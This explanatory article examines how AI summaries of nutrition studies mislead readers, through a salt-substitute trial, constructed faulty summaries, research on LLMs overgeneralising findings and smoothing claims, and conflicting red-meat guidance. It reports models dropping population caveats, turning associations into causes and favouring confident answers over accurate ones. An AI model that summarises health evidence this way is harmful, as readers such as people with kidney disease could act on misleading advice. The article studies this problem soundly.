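# AI summaries of nutrition research: how they mislead readers and who is responsible for the errors

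## How nutrition research reaches readers through AI summaries

An AI summary is a short text based on one study, several studies or a set of web pages and written by a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Many people now read about nutrition research in this form. Google places an AI summary, called an AI Overview, above its search results for many questions about food and health, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer the same questions. These summaries can mislead readers even when they contain no invented facts. They may give one result of a trial and omit another, leave out which group of people a result applies to, or offer a single conclusion where the studies disagree.

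Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health or medical reason, based on a June 2026 survey. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% use chatbots for health information at least monthly, almost as many as use social media (31%). AI Overviews also reach people who never set out to consult an AI. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* that 60% of US adults read them, though this figure covers all subjects, not only health.

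Diet is among the most common health topics people ask AI about. In a US survey that HealthDay covered in April 2026, 59% of people who had used AI for health care information in the past 30 days had asked about nutrition or exercise, about the same share as had asked about physical symptoms. Good Morning America reports a figure of 20% for diet and fitness information from another Pew survey, though news reports differ on whether that means 20% of all adults or of chatbot users. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in *eClinicalMedicine*, repeats OpenAI's own count that over 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. None of these figures measures how many people changed what they ate.

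### Study designs and measures of risk

In an observational study, researchers record what people eat and what later happens to them, without changing anything. In *Read This, Not That*, Guyenet cites a 2022 study in which British adults who drank two to three cups of coffee a day had less heart disease and fewer deaths than those who drank none. Coffee may have protected them, but coffee drinkers may also differ from abstainers in income, smoking or existing illness, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

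A randomised trial deals with this by assigning diets at random. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference too big to be luck probably comes from the diet. But trials of food are hard to run. Heart disease develops over many years, and as Guyenet notes, it is hard to get people to stick to an assigned diet outside a research facility. Much of the evidence therefore comes from observational studies, most of which rely on people's own, often inaccurate, accounts of what they eat. Someone who eats less of one food also usually eats more of another, so every result depends on the replacement food.

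Studies report results in relative or absolute terms. A relative risk (or rate ratio, when researchers count events over time) is the rate in one group divided by the rate in the other, and an absolute difference is one rate minus the other. A reader who sees only "50% lower" cannot tell whether the risk fell from 20 cases in a thousand to 10 or from 2 in a million to 1.

### The Salt Substitute and Stroke Study

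The example from here on is a trial reported in *Effect of salt substitution on cardiovascular events and death* (Neal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The trial followed 20,995 people from 600 villages in rural China for an average of 4.74 years. Participants either had a history of stroke or were at least 60 years old with high blood pressure. The researchers randomly assigned whole villages so that members of one family would not end up in different groups. Half the villages received a salt made of 75% sodium chloride (ordinary table salt) and 25% potassium chloride, while the other half kept using regular salt.

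The table gives events per 1,000 person-years, a person-year being one person followed for one year. The last column is simple subtraction.

| Outcome | Salt substitute | Regular salt | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 29.14 | 33.65 | 0.86 (0.77 to 0.96) | 4.51 fewer |
| Major cardiovascular events | 49.09 | 56.29 | 0.87 (0.80 to 0.94) | 7.20 fewer |
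| Death from any cause | 39.28 | 44.61 | 0.88 (0.82 to 0.95) | 5.33 fewer |
| Serious adverse events attributed to high blood potassium | 3.35 | 3.30 | 1.04 (0.80 to 1.37) | 0.05 more |

The substitute lowered the stroke rate by 14% in relative terms, or about four and a half strokes per 1,000 people per year. About 220 people had to use it for a year to prevent one stroke. That is a large benefit for a cheap change, but it depends on these people's starting risk of stroke. Nearly three quarters of them had already had one. If the same 14% reduction held for someone whose yearly risk is 2 in 1,000, that risk would fall by about 0.3 in 1,000.

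Who was excluded from the trial matters just as much. Kidneys clear potassium from the blood, and a high level (hyperkalaemia) can disturb the heart's rhythm. According to its registry entry, which Veeva reproduces, the trial excluded anyone with serious kidney impairment, anyone taking potassium supplements or a potassium-sparing diuretic (a drug that makes the body hold on to potassium), and anyone living with such a person. It also excluded people who ate most of their meals away from home.

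Specialists also had reservations about the safety result. In the editorial that accompanied the trial, quoted in Physician's Weekly, Julie Ingelfinger pointed out that nobody had monitored potassium levels over time, so episodes of high potassium may have gone unnoticed. *Potassium-Enriched Salt to Lower Stroke Risk* (Shimamura, Turk and colleagues, 2022) summarizes a discussion among kidney specialists who raised the same point and doubted whether the findings would apply outside China. Most sodium in the Chinese diet comes from salt that people add while cooking at home, whereas in North America most of it comes from manufactured food, which switching salt at home would not change.

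Later work has not removed that doubt. *Nutrition and Hypertension Researches in 2023* describes a pooled analysis of 16 trials that found about 5 fewer deaths per 1,000 participants a year but rated the certainty of the evidence as low, because every trial with data on deaths took place in China or Taiwan, among people who were older or at higher risk. In November 2026, a review, *Lifestyle Changes for the Treatment of Hypertension*, still traced the evidence on cardiovascular disease and deaths largely to this one study.

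### From the trial to the reader

There are several steps between those villages and a person typing "is salt substitute good for you?", and somebody makes a choice at each one. The investigators choose whom to enrol and what to measure. The authors then write an abstract, the one-paragraph summary at the start of a paper, and the journal's editors approve it. The abstract of this trial describes who took part and gives the potassium result. It does not mention the exclusions, so a person or machine that reads only the abstract cannot learn from it that the trial excluded people with serious kidney disease.

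Press officers, journalists, hospitals and professional societies then write web pages about the paper. The American College of Cardiology's *Salt Substitute and Stroke Study* (2021) lists the exclusions but changes "serious" kidney impairment to "known kidney disease", a much wider group. Shimamura and colleagues join the entry conditions with "and", wrongly implying that every participant had had a stroke and was also over 60 with high blood pressure. These are careful pages by specialists, and the changes in meaning are small, but they can be much larger. When Guyenet traced the coffee finding, he found a fairly cautious paper, a press release that emphasized its less cautious statements, and then a CNN headline that read "Coffee lowers risk of heart problems and early death". Such overstatement is older than AI, and an AI system that draws on these pages takes it in.

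The developer of an AI system builds the model, and the deployer offers it to the public. Google is both for its AI Overviews, while a charity that runs a dietary chatbot on another company's model is only a deployer. In a system with web search, software turns the reader's question into a query, selects pages or passages, and gives them to the model along with the question and the deployer's instructions. Employees of these organizations have decided how the search ranks pages, how much of each page the model receives, and how long the answer may be.

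The LLM writes its answer one small piece of text at a time. It computes how probable each possible next piece is, given all the text so far, then selects one and repeats. When the input includes a study, the study's words strongly affect those probabilities, which is why the summary usually resembles its source. But the basic procedure has no separate step that compares the finished sentences with the study or marks a detail such as "excluded people with kidney disease" as essential. A developer can add such a check, either as another program or as a second pass by the model.

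When a model answers from training alone, it has no study to consult, only the numerical settings left by training, which blend the trial with thousands of articles, adverts and forum posts about salt. A reader therefore has no particular source to check the answer against. The answer may also be out of date. The World Health Organization's guideline *Use of lower-sodium salt substitutes* appeared on 27 January 2025, so a model whose training text ended in 2024 could not draw on it. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, point out that such a model presents outdated advice with the same confidence as settled knowledge. They argue that web search helps but does not guarantee that reliable evidence comes first, and that the blended answer can hide disagreement or gaps in the evidence.

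The reader, who is last in the chain, chooses the question and decides what to do with the answer. Doctors, dietitians and pharmacists may never hear about that answer. Regulators are outside the chain but can set duties for most of those in it.

### One faithful summary and three faulty ones

The four texts below are constructed examples and not the output of any system. Each faulty one isolates a single kind of error, though in practice the kinds mix. A faithful summary of the trial could run as follows:

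> In a randomised trial in rural China, 20,995 people who had had a stroke, or were 60 or older with high blood pressure, used either regular salt or a substitute made of three-quarters sodium chloride and one-quarter potassium chloride. Over nearly five years, the substitute group had fewer strokes (29 against 34 per 1,000 people a year) and fewer deaths (39 against 45). Serious events attributed to high blood potassium were about equally rare in both groups, but the trial did not routinely measure blood potassium. It excluded people with serious kidney disease and people taking potassium supplements or potassium-sparing diuretics, so it cannot show that the substitute is safe for them.

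That takes more than a hundred words for one study. Shorter answers have to leave something out, and the trouble starts with what goes. Here is selective content, the reporting of some results without others that would change the reader's conclusion:

> In a trial of 20,995 people in rural China who had had a stroke, or were 60 or older with high blood pressure, a salt with a quarter less sodium cut strokes by 14% and deaths by 12%. People with serious kidney disease did not take part.

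Each statement is true, but a reader will conclude that less sodium prevented the strokes, which the trial's own measurements make doubtful. Shimamura and colleagues discuss urine samples from some participants, which indicate that sodium intake fell by only about 8% while potassium intake rose by about 56%. The kidney specialists argued at length over which change was responsible for the reduction in strokes. This version omits that the product contains potassium, so someone on a potassium-sparing diuretic would see no reason for caution. It also gives the percentages without the underlying rates.

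Another text keeps the rates and the potassium but loses the population caveat, the statement of whom a finding applies to and whom it does not:

> Switching from table salt to a potassium-enriched substitute prevents four to five strokes and about five deaths per 1,000 people each year, with no increase in dangerous potassium levels.

The promised benefit is far too large for a healthy 30-year-old, and this trial gives no basis for reassuring a person with failing kidneys about potassium. The George Institute promotes the switch worldwide, but its digest of the WHO guideline, *Use of lower-sodium salt substitutes* (2025), still says there is reason to expect a higher risk of hyperkalaemia if people with chronic kidney disease, or people taking potassium supplements or potassium-sparing diuretics, consume too much of these salts. A good caveat need not alarm everyone with a kidney problem,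 though. The same digest reports that clinicians in Singapore consider the products safe in early-stage kidney disease and tell late-stage patients to limit salt of every kind. Researchers have examined 4,900 summaries of studies in an experiment to measure how often LLMs broaden claims in this way.

The last fault is the flattened contradiction, one conclusion where the underlying studies or expert bodies disagree:

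> Trials show that potassium-enriched salt does not raise potassium in the blood, and experts recommend it.

A second large trial contradicts the first half of that sentence. The DECIDE-Salt trial, which covered 1,612 people aged 55 or over in 48 care homes in China, tested a substitute with the same share of potassium chloride, and its investigators took blood samples. Among the 1,086 residents with follow-up samples, blood potassium rose above the trial's threshold (5.5 millimoles per litre) in 7.0% of those on the substitute and 2.4% of those on usual salt. The adjusted risk was about three times as high with the substitute. The investigators found no medical harm linked to these readings, and the substitute group had fewer cardiovascular events. The result for deaths was inconclusive.

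The two trials conflict less than they seem to. Neal and colleagues counted serious medical events and did not routinely test blood, while the DECIDE-Salt team tested blood and found raised potassium levels that mostly did not last. The participants also differed. According to *Potassium-Enriched Salt Substitutes*, a review of clinical guidelines, DECIDE-Salt enrolled people regardless of their potassium risk, whereas all other studies had screened in some way. However, under the DECIDE-Salt protocol, anyone with a high reading was sent to a doctor and taken off the substitute if the doctor confirmed the diagnosis. The absence of harm therefore applies to people whose blood was being checked, and a shopper who has just read an AI Overview does not have that monitoring.

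"Experts recommend it" also hides a different kind of disagreement, between official guidelines. WHO primarily advises people to use less sodium, and suggests the substitutes only for those who use table salt anyway. It made that suggestion conditional because the evidence was of low certainty, and addressed it to adults in general, excluding children and people with kidney impairment. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises older people, pregnant women, people with diabetes or kidney disease and people on certain blood pressure drugs not to use potassium-based substitutes. The review of guidelines finds the rationale for so broad a warning unclear, and it may well be right, but a British reader of 70 ought to learn that the national guidance advises against the product.

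### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose a man with advanced kidney disease reads the summary without the caveat about who was studied, switches to a potassium-based salt substitute, and ends up in hospital with dangerously high potassium. People who argue about who is responsible often misunderstand each other because the question can mean four different things and they have different ones in mind.

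Responsibility can mean having caused the harm. The abstract that omitted the exclusions, the software that fetched the abstract instead of the full paper, the text the LLM produced, and the man's own purchase all helped cause it. A cause doesn't have to be a person or involve any wrongdoing.

To deserve blame for a harm, a person or organisation must have contributed to it, have known of the danger or been in a position to know, and have been able to act otherwise. Authors who left the exclusions out of a short abstract contributed to the harm, but it would be harsh to blame them much, since they wrote for doctors who could turn to the full paper. A developer that released its system unchanged after its own tests showed that it drops kidney warnings would deserve much more blame. The LLM is also a cause of the harm, but on the usual view it cannot deserve blame.

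Liability, the legal duty to compensate someone for harm, does not always follow blame. Some laws make a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness, and a careless party may pay nothing if the injured person cannot prove that the carelessness caused the harm. With chatbots, that proof is often missing. DeVerna and colleagues observe that only the company operating the model can see an exchange, and that a user may never link a later illness to it. The doctors of the man poisoned by bromide after consulting ChatGPT could not retrieve the responses he had received.

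Finally, responsibility for preventing harm can fall to someone who did not cause the risk. For potassium salts, the George Institute proposes clear labels and education, which would be work for manufacturers and health professionals. It is less settled who should prevent harm from AI summaries. According to the *eClinicalMedicine* editorial, purpose-built AI health tools typically count as medical devices, while general-purpose platforms like ChatGPT fall outside the traditional regulatory frameworks.

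## An experiment on 4,900 AI summaries of studies

Blame for a misleading summary depends partly on what the developer could have known. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) had ten LLMs write 4,900 summaries of scientific texts and counted how often a summary contained a broader claim than its source, a fault called overgeneralisation. Newer models have since replaced all ten.

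### How the researchers counted broad claims

Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 abstracts from four medical journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and 100 from four journals with a wider scope, including *Nature* and *Science*. They added 100 full articles reporting clinical studies, each with a matching summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest that experts write for doctors. They tested four models that were in wide use when the study began in January 2024, and six newer ones in March 2025.

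The experiment used three prompts (the instructions a user types). The first was just a request for a summary. The second added the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had improved LLM answers in earlier research. The third included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

Two coders then checked the conclusions of every text for generics, results in the present tense, and recommendations. A generic describes a whole category in the present tense without giving a quantity, so "people benefit from a Mediterranean diet" could mean some people, most or all. The coders looked for results in the present tense ("lowers" instead of "lowered") because the past tense ties a result to the people studied. A text with at least one of the three kinds of wording counted as "generalised", and a text with none counted as "restricted". Another researcher recoded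 100 of the texts without knowing which came from LLMs, and mostly agreed with the original coding (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

The researchers calculated the main percentages by subtraction. For ChatGPT-4o with the simple prompt, 20 of 100 abstracts had a generalised conclusion and 65 of the 100 summaries did, so they reported 45% overgeneralisation. They also compared each summary with its own abstract and found that 48 summaries were broader and 3 were narrower.

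### How far the models differed

The table gives the number of generalised texts per 100 for the medical abstracts, the only ones on which the researchers tested all ten models. A dash means they did not try that prompt.

| Text | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
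| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek did worst, overgeneralising in 26% to 73% of cases depending on the model and prompt. Summaries by the Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not differ significantly from the abstracts, so chance could explain the gap, but a real difference is still possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 generalised summaries, twice the number in the abstracts, and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41. Only the ChatGPT-4.5 result passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.047, compared with p = 0.064 for Claude), but a difference of one summary is too small to be a good reason for choosing one model over the other.

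Newer models mostly did worse than older ones from the same company. The exception was ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a research preview.

The results also depended heavily on the kind of journal. Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion, but 108 of all 200 did, so 88 of the 100 general science abstracts must have had one. The same subtraction gives between 83 and 91 for summaries by the four older models with the simple prompt. Most of the general science abstracts already generalised, so nearly all of the measured effect comes from models generalising the cautious conclusions of medical abstracts.

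The older models' most common change was to turn a limited statement into a generic one, which happened in 13 to 53 of each model's 200 summaries with the simple prompt. They rarely added a recommendation (3 to 6 of 200 summaries), and each model dropped recommendations more often than it added them.

For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the LLM summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the LLM summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the number of texts with a broad claim divided by the number without, so "nearly five times" as likely, the wording in news stories and the paper itself, is not quite right. If 20 of 100 expert summaries had a broad claim, the odds would be 20 to 80, and an odds ratio of 4.85 would give about 55 of 100 LLM summaries, or nearly three times as many. The odds ratio also varied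 widely between models. Based on the paper's regression figures, it was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo used through its programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. No Claude or LLaMA model took part in this comparison.

### Coffee, the Mediterranean diet and diabetes after pregnancy

Three of the paper's examples concern food or lifestyle. The researchers picked their examples at random, so these are not the worst cases.

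A study of coffee and premature atrial contractions (early heartbeats that start in the heart's upper chambers) reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "*did* not result in significantly more" of them per day than avoiding caffeine. In ChatGPT-3.5's summary, coffee "*does* not significantly increase" them. The present tense makes a result about certain people over a certain time read like a general fact about coffee. Someone with a heart rhythm disorder could conclude that coffee is safe for them, without knowing whether anyone like them took part. "Not significantly more" also means only that the researchers could not distinguish any increase from chance, which is easier to miss when the sentence sounds like an established fact.

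The next example comes from a study of women who have had gestational diabetes, which develops during pregnancy. The authors reported that each additional "optimal modifiable factor *was associated* with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional "healthy lifestyle choice significantly *lowers*" the risk. Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but the change from association to cause is surely worse. The study was observational, so other differences between the women could explain the link. A reader of the summary would infer that any single improvement, such as giving up sugary drinks, will cut her own risk, which the original sentence doesn't claim.

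Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary of a paper on the Mediterranean diet turned a description of the results into advice. The paper called its results relevant to clinical practice, "*supporting* the use of" the diet in secondary prevention (preventing further illness in people who already have heart disease). The summary said that the diet "*should be considered* as a preferred dietary approach" for such patients, particularly men. This is a smaller change than in the other two examples, since the paper was already close to a recommendation. But "preferred" suggests that the diet beat the alternatives in general, when a study can rank a diet only against whatever it was compared with. A patient who is doing well on another diet might switch for no good reason.

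A summary can stay very close to its source and still widen the claim by changing one verb. *Not too long do read* (Lyu and Ke, 2025) compared very short summaries by five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with summaries by researchers, and found that the models reused more of the abstract's wording. On average, 33% to 40% of the words in the models' summaries did not appear in the abstract, compared with 46% for the researchers.

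### Asking for accuracy, and turning down the temperature

In this experiment, asking chatbots to be accurate raised the odds of a generalised conclusion to 1.9 times those with the simple prompt (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's generalised summaries rose from 46 to 87, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. The researchers tested only one accuracy instruction, "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing", which doesn't mention tense, participants or advice. Even so, it would be hard to blame a reader who took this seemingly obvious precaution and still got a misleading summary.

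Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each next piece of text. The software raises each candidate's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that after the word "coffee" a model gives "did" a probability of 60% and "does" 40%. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities don't change. At 0.7, the probability of "does" falls to about 36%. At 0, the software always chooses the most likely word, which here is "did".

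The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Peters and Chin-Yee don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that a model summarising an abstract usually gives the abstract's own wording the highest probability. Temperature 0 would not help where the broader word is already the most likely. Only 400 of the 4,900 summaries used temperature 0, and most people cannot change the temperature because ordinary chatbot pages don't offer the option. Developers can change it, and so can deployers if the developer allows it.

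### Possible causes

The paper proposes several explanations, none of which the experiment tested.

LLMs may have learned to overgeneralise from the writing of scientists, who often generalise beyond their samples. That would fit with the models broadening the claims in cautious medical abstracts but leaving the already broad claims in science abstracts roughly as they were. It doesn't explain why newer models did worse.

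For that, Peters and Chin-Yee look to later stages of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers ask people to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce highly rated kinds of answer more often. If the raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers to hedged or complicated ones, the adjustment will favour broad claims. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* says models might learn to favour answers that sound helpful "even at the expense of accuracy". Other researchers have found that this kind of training can make models overconfident, which is indirect support. Peters and Chin-Yee also point to ChatGPT-4.5, which was still in development and generalised less than most of the newer models. That is weak evidence, because it rests on one model and the Claude models with low scores were finished products.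 A proper test would compare how much the same model overgeneralises in its summaries before and after the training on ratings, but outsiders usually can't get the earlier version.

The researchers also mention catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages skills a model already had. They suggest that the accuracy prompt may work somewhat like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, which makes the thought hard to avoid, but they say this remains to be tested.

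### Problems with the measure

Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether a broad claim went beyond the source, not whether the evidence justified it. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that this measures fidelity to a text rather than exaggeration, and that readers expect some interpretation in a summary.

One of the paper's own examples supports his point. The original study said that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers than no surgery. DeepSeek's summary began "The study concluded that" and said surgery "is associated" with fewer of them, keeping both the comparison and the restriction to adults with obesity. The researchers coded this as an overgeneralisation, but it seems unlikely to mislead readers.

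The measure can also miss serious faults. A summary of the salt substitute trial would pass if it kept to the past tense and gave no advice, even if it didn't mention the potassium or that the trial excluded people with serious kidney disease. The measure compares summaries with abstracts, and this trial's abstract doesn't mention the exclusion either.

Grawitch also argues that abstracts are unusually cautious and that authors generalise much more freely in the discussion section of a paper. Thelwall (2026) provides some evidence against this in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*. He had an LLM rate how strongly authors stated their main result in different parts of thousands of articles from eight journals. In six of the journals, including *Healthcare* and *Agronomy*, the discussion was the least confident part. The ratings measure strength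 rather than breadth, and one publisher owns all eight journals, none of which was in the 2025 experiment. But if abstracts in nutrition follow the same pattern, a model that copies an abstract faithfully will pass on its authors' overconfidence, and this way of counting will record no error. The authors and editors would be responsible for that overconfidence.

The method has faults, but it is public, and any developer can apply it to a new model before release. Since the paper appeared in April 2025, it has been hard for developers to argue that they could not have known about the problem.

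### How laypeople, experts and LLMs read a generic

Whether broad wording matters depends on how people read it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested 18 one-sentence research conclusions from psychology and biomedicine on 192 laypeople and 240 experts, mostly psychologists or biomedical researchers. They also gave the sentences to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each. Each conclusion came in three versions: a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), a past-tense version, and a hedged one with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated on five-point scales how widely the conclusion applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people", and how credible it was.

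The table shows how far each group's ratings of generics differed from those of laypeople, in points on those scales.

| Group | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 0.32 lower | 0.22 lower |
| Biomedical researchers | 0.48 lower | 0.24 lower |
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.25 higher | 1.05 higher |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.53 higher | 0.69 higher |

So a scientist who writes "statins reduce the risk" probably means something narrower than a layperson takes from it. Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, which suggests that the difference comes from knowing the field rather than from having an advanced degree.

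Participants judged past-tense versions to be narrower than generics by 0.36 points on average, and very slightly more credible. But laypeople still read the past tense broadly, and the gap between them and the psychologists and biomedical researchers was even wider on those sentences. Peters and Chin-Yee had recommended that developers make their models report results in the past tense. If Peters and colleagues are right, that would help ordinary readers less than one might hope. Stating who took part would probably help more.

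When asked how best to report a typical positive finding, 64% of the people chose "this study suggests", and 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, while DeepSeek's choices mostly matched the people's. These results only hint at why LLMs write so many generics, because an LLM's ratings are not beliefs and rating a sentence is a different task from writing a summary. The evidence is also limited because nearly all the laypeople had a bachelor's degree and none of the 18 conclusions was about diet.

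### Press releases and news stories

*NEJM Journal Watch* is a demanding standard for comparison because specialists write it for doctors. Someone who doesn't ask a chatbot about a new diet study is more likely to read a news story than *Journal Watch*, and health news has a long history of exaggeration. In 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared press releases from British universities with the underlying research papers and the resulting news stories. They found that much of the exaggeration in health news was already in the press releases.

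Publicity for the 2025 experiment was itself misleading. Utrecht University, where Peters works, announced that LLMs produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That figure came from one model with one prompt, and the researchers had counted broad conclusions, not inaccurate ones. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* then reported that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely to oversimplify than human experts. The comparison with experts covered only 600 summaries, none of them by a Llama model.

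Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press officers have stronger reasons to hype a result than the writers of a medical digest. They left that comparison to future research, so we cannot tell from their odds ratio whether people who switch from health news to a chatbot become better or worse informed.

### Tests on 2026 models

No one seems to have repeated the 2025 coding of summaries with models from 2026. Grawitch tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Peters and Chin-Yee's article as the text, and did not reliably get the same kinds of generalisation, though he notes that this is only an anecdote.

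*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five LLMs, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Raters who did not know who or what had written each summary found the human ones more informative and more faithful to the source, but found those by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. Changing the prompt or the temperature did not alter the human lead. But faithfulness ratings cover every kind of error, so they cannot show how often the models broadened a claim.

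The closest test is *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), which studied systems that search for documents and write a long report with citations. The paper calls a conclusion "smoothed" if it is stronger or broader than the cited documents justify. To measure this, one LLM extracts the report's main conclusions, and other LLMs search the cited documents for evidence that supports, limits or contradicts each one. Another LLM then scores each conclusion from 1 (not smoothed) to 5, and the researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading.

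On the largest of Singha Roy and colleagues' four sets of questions, 27% and 29% of conclusions from two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 3 or more. The figure was just over half for Claude Opus 5.5, about 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The problem evidently persists, but the ranking of companies has changed, which is a reason to distrust Peters and Chin-Yee's older advice to use Claude for research summaries. However, the two tests measure different things, and the examples that Singha Roy and colleagues print come from computer science and mathematics, not nutrition. Their percentages may also be too high, because a human annotator who checked a sample agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more.

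LLMs can often recognise a study's limits when asked directly. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which used papers on microbes and cancer, most LLM ratings of the strength of evidence matched the experts' consensus or were one level away. This suggests that smoothing depends less on whether a system can spot limitations than on what it includes in the report and how much of the source text it retrieves. Singha Roy and colleagues found that the smaller GPT-5.6 model opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, the systems used short search extracts, which are unlikely to include a caveat about the study population.

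The researchers then gave both models the full documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of materially misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for the GPT model and from 61% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 5. The instructions or the documents alone did much less. So a careful prompt can help, but mainly when the model has the full text. Readers can provide that by pasting in the whole paper, if it isn't behind a paywall, but only the company running an AI search can provide it for search summaries.

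## Summarising studies that disagree: red and processed meat

Pasting in the whole paper helps when there is only one, but most questions about diet have dozens, and they rarely all agree. Red and processed meat are a good test case because two expert groups reviewed much the same kind of evidence four years apart and gave advice that sounds opposite.

### The cancer agency's finding

Twenty-two experts from ten countries considered more than 800 studies for the International Agency for Research on Cancer, the World Health Organization's cancer agency (IARC, 2015). They classified processed meat, such as ham, sausages and hot dogs, as carcinogenic to humans, and red meat as "probably" carcinogenic. They also concluded that each 50 g of processed meat (about one hot dog) eaten daily raises the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%.

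"Carcinogenic" describes how sure the experts were that processed meat can cause cancer, not how often it does. Tobacco smoke is in the same class but is far more dangerous. In a video about the evaluation, IARC called the risk from meat small and compared it to the risk of lung cancer from passive smoking. It still thought the risk was important for public health because so many people eat these products.

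The 18% is a relative increase, so the number of extra cases depends on how common the disease is. Western Livestock Journal's *New study links red meat to cancer* uses the example of 5 people in 100 getting colorectal cancer. A livestock trade paper is not an ideal source, but this is a reasonable round number for lifetime risk in a rich country. An 18% increase raises 5 in 100 to 5.9, or 9 extra cases among 1,000 people who eat 50 g every day. With a starting risk of 4 in 100, there would be about 7 extra cases.

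### The panel that advised no change

NutriRECS is an international group of researchers who set out to write dietary guidelines by stricter methods than usual. *Unprocessed Red Meat and Processed Meat Consumption* (Johnston, Zeraatkar and colleagues, 2019) presents the group's advice that adults continue to eat as much red and processed meat as they already do. Eleven of the 14 panel members voted for this, and the other three wanted to suggest eating less. The panel called its advice a weak recommendation, meaning that it expected most well-informed people to follow it and a minority to choose differently. As The Cancer Letter noted, the advice contradicted almost all other guidelines. The British one, for example, sets a limit of 70 g a day for red and processed meat together.

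The panel estimated what would happen if 1,000 people ate three fewer servings a week. The table gives its estimates, with the certainty of the evidence in brackets. The last column comes from studies that compared whole diets rather than meat alone.

| Outcome per 1,000 people | Less unprocessed red meat | Less processed meat | Whole diets lower in red or processed meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular deaths over 10.8 years | 4 fewer (very low) | 4 fewer (very low) | 6 fewer (very low) |
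| Type 2 diabetes over 10.8 years | 6 fewer (low) | 12 fewer (very low) | 14 fewer (very low) |
| Cancer deaths over a lifetime | 7 fewer (low) | 8 fewer (low) | 12 fewer (low) |

These numbers are closer to IARC's than the advice suggests. *Reduction of red and processed meat intake and cancer mortality and incidence* (2019), one of the reviews behind the guideline, counts 50 g of processed meat as a serving, so three servings a week is 150 g. IARC's 18% is for 350 g a week. For 150 g, it becomes about 7% (1.18 to the power 3/7), which means roughly 3 fewer colorectal cancers per 1,000 people if the starting risk is 5 in 100. NutriRECS found 1 to 8 fewer per 1,000 for the cancer outcomes that showed any difference, including colorectal cancer. The two groups disagree mainly about whether meat causes the difference, and about what people should do if it does.

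### Why the advice differs

IARC asked whether meat can cause cancer. Its director said the results would help governments weigh the risks of meat against its nutritional value, leaving dietary advice to others. NutriRECS asked whether an individual adult should eat three fewer servings a week for their own health, and deliberately left out the environment and animal welfare. Both groups could be right, because a hazard can be real but too small for a particular person to care about.

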